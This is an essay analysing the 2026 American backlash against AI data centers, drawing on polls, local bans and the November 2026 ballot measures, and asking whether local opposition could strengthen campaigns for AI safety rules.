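By May 2026, a tracking website had counted at least 268 local groups opposed to data centers, with over 300,000 people across 37 states, according to Mother Jones' *Turns out, nobody wants a data center in their backyard* (2026). Some of those people may only have joined an online group, but the AI safety movement has no comparable network of local organizations in the United States.

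In the Milltown poll, only 8% of data center opponents knew of one near their home. Pew found that living near one hardly affected people's views, as Fortune (2026) reports. Living near a dispute over one may matter more. In Climate Power's poll, voters nationwide viewed data centers favorably by 39% to 35%, but rural voters in counties with a contested project viewed them unfavorably by 46% to 34%. The disputes may have turned those voters against data centers, or the disputes may have arisen because those voters already disliked them.

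Local governments responded mostly with temporary bans. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) counted more than 50 counties with bans by May and at least 88 cancelled projects since 2021. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a closed mill. By summer, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers.

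The tracking project Data Center Watch estimates that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion in projects from March to June 2025, according to Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). The total counts blocked and delayed projects the same way, so it includes a $17 billion development near Atlanta that a county had put on hold for 180 days.

Politicians noticed the change. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had boasted about a $20 billion investment by Amazon. But in August 2026, while a Republican opponent campaigned to halt data centers, Shapiro attacked "predatory developers" and imposed strict requirements on them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. In Wisconsin, a Republican ally of President Trump ran advertisements attacking a Democrat for welcoming AI data centers.

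### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other outlets count from nearly 40 to 47 measures, but they agree that the industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people. Voters there rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects.

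Many of the measures were milder than the word "ban" suggests. A common type, especially in the Midwest, capped a facility's power use, typically at 25 megawatts. Others imposed a pause, for example of 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports in its headline that all ten states voted to ban data centers, but the article identifies at least six localities that voted specifically for bans. The strictest measures included a ten-year ban in Kansas on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

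Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, approved outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on local measures, 77% of which favored restrictions. These voters were well under 1% of the national electorate, and they lived in places where residents or officials cared enough to put data centers on the ballot. Still, the result is close to Heatmap's national figure of 75%, which suggests that the opposition found in polls carries over to actual votes.

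The campaign group Data Center Resistance says that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, these votes are evidence that movements don't succeed mainly because they have money. Organization still mattered, since residents had started more than half of the measures.

The effect of data centers on candidates' results is less clear. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown called Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won 50% to 45.1%. Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium, became the first Democrat to win the Texas governorship in more than 30 years. But Democrats did well across the country, including in races with little connection to data centers. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) also quotes a professor in Ohio who warned against reading too much into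 the results.

An NBC exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the 56% may include voters who cared about jobs or chatbots but not about data centers.

### Why people object

Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* describes a review of several polls by Andy Masley, a writer who often defends AI against environmental criticism. Masley concluded that people are mainly reacting to reported local harms. The Harvard–MIT survey partly supports this. According to Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), people's views on how a data center would affect quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other factor in explaining their support. Axios reports that these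 views were twice as important as electricity prices.

Both figures probably overstate the importance of quality of life. People who dislike a project for any reason are likely to tell a pollster that it would make life worse, so this answer may partly express their opposition rather than explain it.

People also think the bargain is unfair. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia experiment that randomly assigned 809 adults to judge one of four facilities within ten miles of their home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. They liked the warehouse most and the landfill least, and they preferred the nuclear plant to the data center.

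People expected a data center to bring fewer benefits to their town than any of the other three facilities. It was also the only facility they expected to benefit the state more than the town, and the country more than the state. A third of those who judged the warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always positively. Only 15% of those who judged the data center mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those who did were skeptical. People also rated data center developers as the most likely to break promises and hurt a community to get ahead.

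The Virginia researchers conclude that people who judge a data center are really judging the AI industry. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that people expect a poor deal from developers they distrust. Nobody in the study judged a data center unconnected to AI, so the study cannot show how much AI affected their judgments. General distrust of big technology companies does not fully explain the results either, because warehouses remind people of Amazon and were still popular.

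There is some evidence that AI itself matters. In another large survey by Milltown, of 6,872 voters, people connected data centers with broader unease about AI and about who would gain from it, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) reports. But Annenberg's results are difficult to explain if fear of AI is the main cause:

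| AI use in the past month | Expect AI to harm the country | Oppose a local data center |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Heavy AI users were far less pessimistic about AI than people who never used it, but almost as likely to reject a data center. Views of AI also stayed flat during the four months when opposition to data centers rose by 12 points. An earlier survey from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) found that AI users were more supportive of data centers, but it took place in December 2025, before most of the rise.

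Dislike of new building in general explains some of the opposition to data centers, but not its strength. In the Public First poll, 58% supported new housing in their community and 15% opposed it, while 35% supported power plants and electrical infrastructure and 33% opposed them. Data centers ranked last of ten kinds of development, with opposition exceeding support by 20 points. In polls cited by the pseudonymous data analyst Cremieux, new transmission lines, which do little local harm, are about as unpopular as coal plants, and data centers are less popular than either. People may therefore be generally more suspicious of large energy and technology projects than of houses or shops.

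Local officials can also refuse a permit for a data center, while nobody votes on the release of an AI model. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) suggests that opposing a data center may feel like the only tangible way to object to AI. Clark and colleagues report similar levels of support for a statewide ban in Texas and Michigan, but 12 counties in Michigan had imposed bans, compared with one in Texas. Texas counties have little authority over zoning, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

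Complaints about noise, bills and a bad deal would explain why people oppose a data center, but most of these complaints are older than the backlash. The sudden rise in opposition probably has more to do with publicity, the number of new proposals, and the discovery in one town after another that opponents could win. AI gives people another reason to object and makes them less likely to believe promises about the benefits.

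### Why stated reasons may mislead

In April 2026 Gallup asked opponents to explain their position in their own words. The Washington Times (2026) reports the share who gave each reason. The shares add up to more than 100% because people could name several reasons.

| Reason for opposing a local AI data center | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of local resources such as water and energy | 50% |
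| Quality of life | 22% |
| Cost of living | 20% |
| Pollution | 16% |
| Other economic effects | 14% |
| Negative views of AI | 14% |

AI may have more to do with this than first appears, because people are often wrong about why they hold an opinion. In a 1977 demonstration, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

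The wording of a question can also affect the answers. Gallup asked about a data center in people's own area, so they naturally talked about local effects. The question also said that the data center was for AI, so some people may have seen no need to mention AI again.

People have a practical reason not to bring up AI at a public meeting about a data center. Suppose Ruth distrusts AI and learns of a data center planned near her home. The council cannot regulate language models, but it can reject a plan that would strain the water supply, so she talks about water. *Local Community Opposition to Data Centers Is Clear and Growing* (2026), a study of local government meetings, charts 15 topics that come up when people discuss data centers, from land use and electricity to noise and traffic, and AI is not one of them.

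None of this proves that fear of AI is the hidden motive for opposing data centers. If a researcher treats complaints about water as disguised fear of AI, no answer could count against the theory. A better test is to tell some people that a building is a data center for AI, tell others that the same building is for ordinary online services, and compare how much each group opposes it.

In February 2026, Echelon Insights asked 1,002 voters whether they would support a local data center, and then whether knowing it would train AI would make them more or less likely to support it. Davis reports in *DIGITAL INSIGHTS* that support among Republicans fell from 49% to 24% when the question mentioned AI. However, the 24% seems to be the share who said that AI would make them *more* likely to support the project. Republicans who supported it either way could have said that AI made no difference, so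 the two numbers do not show a fall.

### Can arguments or money win people over?

Supporters of data centers often say that critics would worry less if they knew how much water and power other industries use. Ransi Clark and Alex Halsey at Caltech tested this claim with 2,247 registered voters in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (2026). They told all the voters that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month of AI training. A random third also learned that this much water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third learned that the electricity would supply 100,000 homes or one new aluminum smelter.

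Over 60% opposed a local data center, and the comparisons made little difference. With about 750 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect of up to roughly five points. The comparisons may also have alarmed some people, since 100,000 homes can sound like a lot to someone who doesn't know what a gigawatt-hour is. A comparison with total local water use might be more reassuring.

*Data Centre Game Plan* (2026), a study by the Canadian consultancy StrategyCorp, likewise concludes that promises convince people but putting water use in context does not. A promise to cover any increase in household electricity bills convinced 49% of people, as did a promise of grants to schools, food banks and libraries. Promising free training convinced 48%, and promising to buy renewable energy convinced 41%. StrategyCorp advises clients on public campaigns, so it has an interest in finding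 that a better campaign would help.

Asking people whether an argument changes their mind makes arguments look stronger than they are. The Rainey Center, which favors building data centers, read eight arguments to voters and asked whether each made them more or less likely to support construction. The highest-scoring argument was that critics had spread lies and that new data centers bring their own power and recycle water. For that argument, "more likely" beat "less likely" by 37 points. Masley is sympathetic to such arguments but distrusts the format, because people may want to seem open to new information and because quite different arguments score about the same. The argument's claim about power is also false for the many data centers that draw from the grid.

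The argument that America must build data centers to compete with China seems less persuasive than arguments about money. In a Noble Predictive Insights survey reported in Power 107's *Poll*, voters chose between competing with China and avoiding the strain that data centers cause. Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 41% for competing and 44% for avoiding the strain, while Harris voters favored avoiding the strain by 63% to 19%.

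Cremieux has a more pessimistic explanation for why arguments about costs and benefits fail. In this account, people often disbelieve the facts, and those who believe them still object because the facts don't address what really bothers them, so good arguments raise support by a few points at best. The Caltech result fits this explanation, though an argument's failure does not show what people's real objection was.

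Developers could offer money instead. The University of Virginia asked 2,642 people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would require more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is only 1.5% of the cost of the $16 billion data center under construction in Saline, Michigan, but few projects are that large.

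A $10,000 payment would win majority support but fall far short of general agreement. About 17% of the Virginia sample already supported a local data center. If the payment persuaded half of the remaining 83%, total support would be about 58.5%. The question was also hypothetical, and some people may have named a price as an opening bid.

The university then ran a randomized experiment that compared different investments in a community, questioning participants before and after. Maura Austin, who wrote the study, said in WVTF's *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (2026) that direct payouts worked best but still did not bring support up to an average level. She also doubted that efficient cooling and quieter equipment would be enough. Meta has announced a $1 billion fund to benefit teachers, police and fire departments in places where it owns or plans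 data centers.

### What the symbol costs

A symbol with so many supporters attracts bad arguments as well as good ones, and the best example is water use. Clark and colleagues think misleading early reports may have exaggerated the problem. When they asked people to name their biggest environmental concern, 27% said water use and more than 45% said electricity. A Washington Examiner column quotes Masley's estimate that all American data centers in 2030 will use only 8% as much water on site as golf uses now.

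The golf comparison leaves out water used to generate the data centers' electricity. A national total is also a poor guide to conditions in one town, where a single large user can strain a small supply even if the industry uses little overall. For a council, the fair measure is how much water a proposed project would take from its local source in a dry summer. Campaigners who claim that AI is draining the country's water risk losing credibility on electricity, where their case is stronger.

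A new data center can lower everyone's electricity bill by sharing the cost of a grid with spare capacity, or raise it if the utility has to build new lines and power plants. The *Examiner* column says that data centers lower prices slightly, while Tom's Hardware reports that bills have risen by up to 76% in the area served by PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States. Fortune reports that in most of the country, storm damage and utilities' other spending have probably raised prices more than data centers have.

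Much depends on who pays for the new equipment. Oregon requires data centers and other very large users to cover their own share, and the state's largest utility has raised their bills by 30%. An Indiana law should make data centers pay most of the costs, but under the first plan filed, other customers would still pay nearly 40%.

The anger at data centers has also spread to solar and wind farms, which many environmentalists want. *Data Centers are Radicalizing People Against Clean Energy* describes local groups that have linked these projects to data centers, often with unclear logic, and begun to oppose them too.

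Supporters of construction also warn that refused projects will move abroad, citing the large AI data centers planned in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. If they do, local bans would cost American towns tax revenue and leave the US government with less control over advanced chips, without reducing the amount of AI in the world. So far, the evidence is better that projects move within the country. Clark and Halsey say that the biggest operators prefer to expand existing sites and worry more about connecting to the grid than about local approval. The US Navy has also invited companies to build on its bases.

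Local limits on data centers can help established companies. According to The National Law Review, the limits slow the construction of new capacity, so existing data centers face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Voters who support limits to punish the industry could therefore protect the companies that built first.

Some supporters of data centers blame foreign influence for the opposition. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who wants to build a huge data center in Utah, said without evidence that protesters there were "proxies for the Chinese government". China might well benefit from the protests, but that does not mean it organized them. The American Energy Institute claims that foreign billionaires have given more than $39 million to the movement. If the institute is right, those donations are a fair subject for scrutiny, but they would not show that a foreign government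 was directing the campaign. Foreign money would also be a poor explanation for an opinion that most Americans share.

Schneier and Sanders support communities' right to judge these projects but worry that the fight draws attention away from the wealth and political influence of AI companies. They estimate that American companies are spending about $750 billion on data centers in 2026, roughly half the size of the enterprise software market, which is only one of the industries AI companies hope to capture. They think the companies can withstand the rejection of many proposals and would rather argue about construction than about how schools, hospitals and offices use AI.

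The case of Saline supports part of this argument. Officials in the township of 3,000 people rejected a data center for OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township settled, which let construction go ahead. Schneier and Sanders say that opponents mostly defeat early, speculative proposals, while well-funded projects survive.

The idea that companies welcome the fight is less convincing. Axios reports that AI executives are in "full panic mode" over it, and Meta would be unlikely to spend $1 billion calming a dispute that served as a useful distraction. The dispute may also draw attention to company power. The Commonwealth Times' *VCU POLL* (2026) reports that residents of Chesterfield County, Virginia, collected more than 2,500 signatures demanding that the county publish its agreements with developers and stop signing secrecy deals.

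### Does the anger carry over to AI safety rules?

A campaigner who fears loss of control over AI might see millions of potential allies among opponents of data centers. They are organized, they have beaten large companies, and they have elected politicians who owe them something. Social Change Lab's British trial also seems to support this alliance, since environmental harm did the most to make people willing to act.

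Annenberg's surveys are the best test so far of whether anger about data centers spreads to AI policy, and they found no sign that it does. The anger grew between spring and summer, but the share of Americans who said the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. That share had room to rise, since almost a third of Americans did not hold this view. However, four months may be too short to see an effect, and the average could stay flat if some people moved in each direction.

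The amount of money it would take to win opponents' support is another reason for doubt. If most opponents believed that a data center would help build something that could kill everyone, they would be unlikely to accept it for $10,000. Some people who would refuse any realistic sum may hold that belief, but others may just love their town or hate noise.

The laws that voters approved also do little about dangerous AI directly. A cap of 25 megawatts would keep out a site like the one in Abilene, Texas, which may reach 1.2 gigawatts, 48 times as much. But the developer can build elsewhere, and the cap requires no safety tests, incident reports or way to shut down a dangerous model. It would also apply to a center that stores hospital records. A national moratorium, by contrast, could slow AI training across the country. Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union,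 count at least 47 winning candidates for Congress who campaigned for one. How those winners vote over the next two years will be better evidence of carry-over than any poll taken so far.

An alliance between residents and AI safety campaigners would face conflicts over aims. If a developer moves to the next county, a family that objected to the noise gets what it wanted, but a safety campaigner gains little. If a company offers quiet cooling, its own power supply and a new fire station, many residents will reasonably want to accept, and they may resent allies who ask them to hold out over superintelligence. But people who have spent a year fighting secrecy deals have learned how to read a contract, question an official and fill a meeting room, and they could use these skills in a campaign for AI safety rules.

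Comparing a PauseAI march of about 300 people with a local 1,800-signature petition against a data center is a weak way to judge which cause has more support, because marching takes most of a day and signing takes a minute. Fewer than 300 of the 1,800 signers might be willing to march, and the march might have many thousands of sympathizers who would sign a petition.

Signature counts give the opposite result. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence has far more signatures than the nearly 50,000 that Data Center Watch recorded on petitions against data centers nationwide from March to June 2025. But anyone in the world could sign the statement, while a local petition can draw only on people who live nearby. Chesterfield County had about 365,000 residents at the last census, including children, so its 2,500 signatures amount to one for every 146 residents, a rate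 that no statement about superintelligence comes close to anywhere.

For a fair comparison, researchers could work with several dozen local groups that oppose data centers and randomly split each group's members in half. Organizers would ask one half to write to Congress in favor of safety tests for advanced AI, and the other half would get an equally long request to write about data centers and electricity bills. The number of letters would show how much support carries over to AI safety when someone members trust connects the two issues. The researchers should also record how many people in each half leave the group, so that organizers know whether talking about rogue AI drives away members who joined because of the noise.
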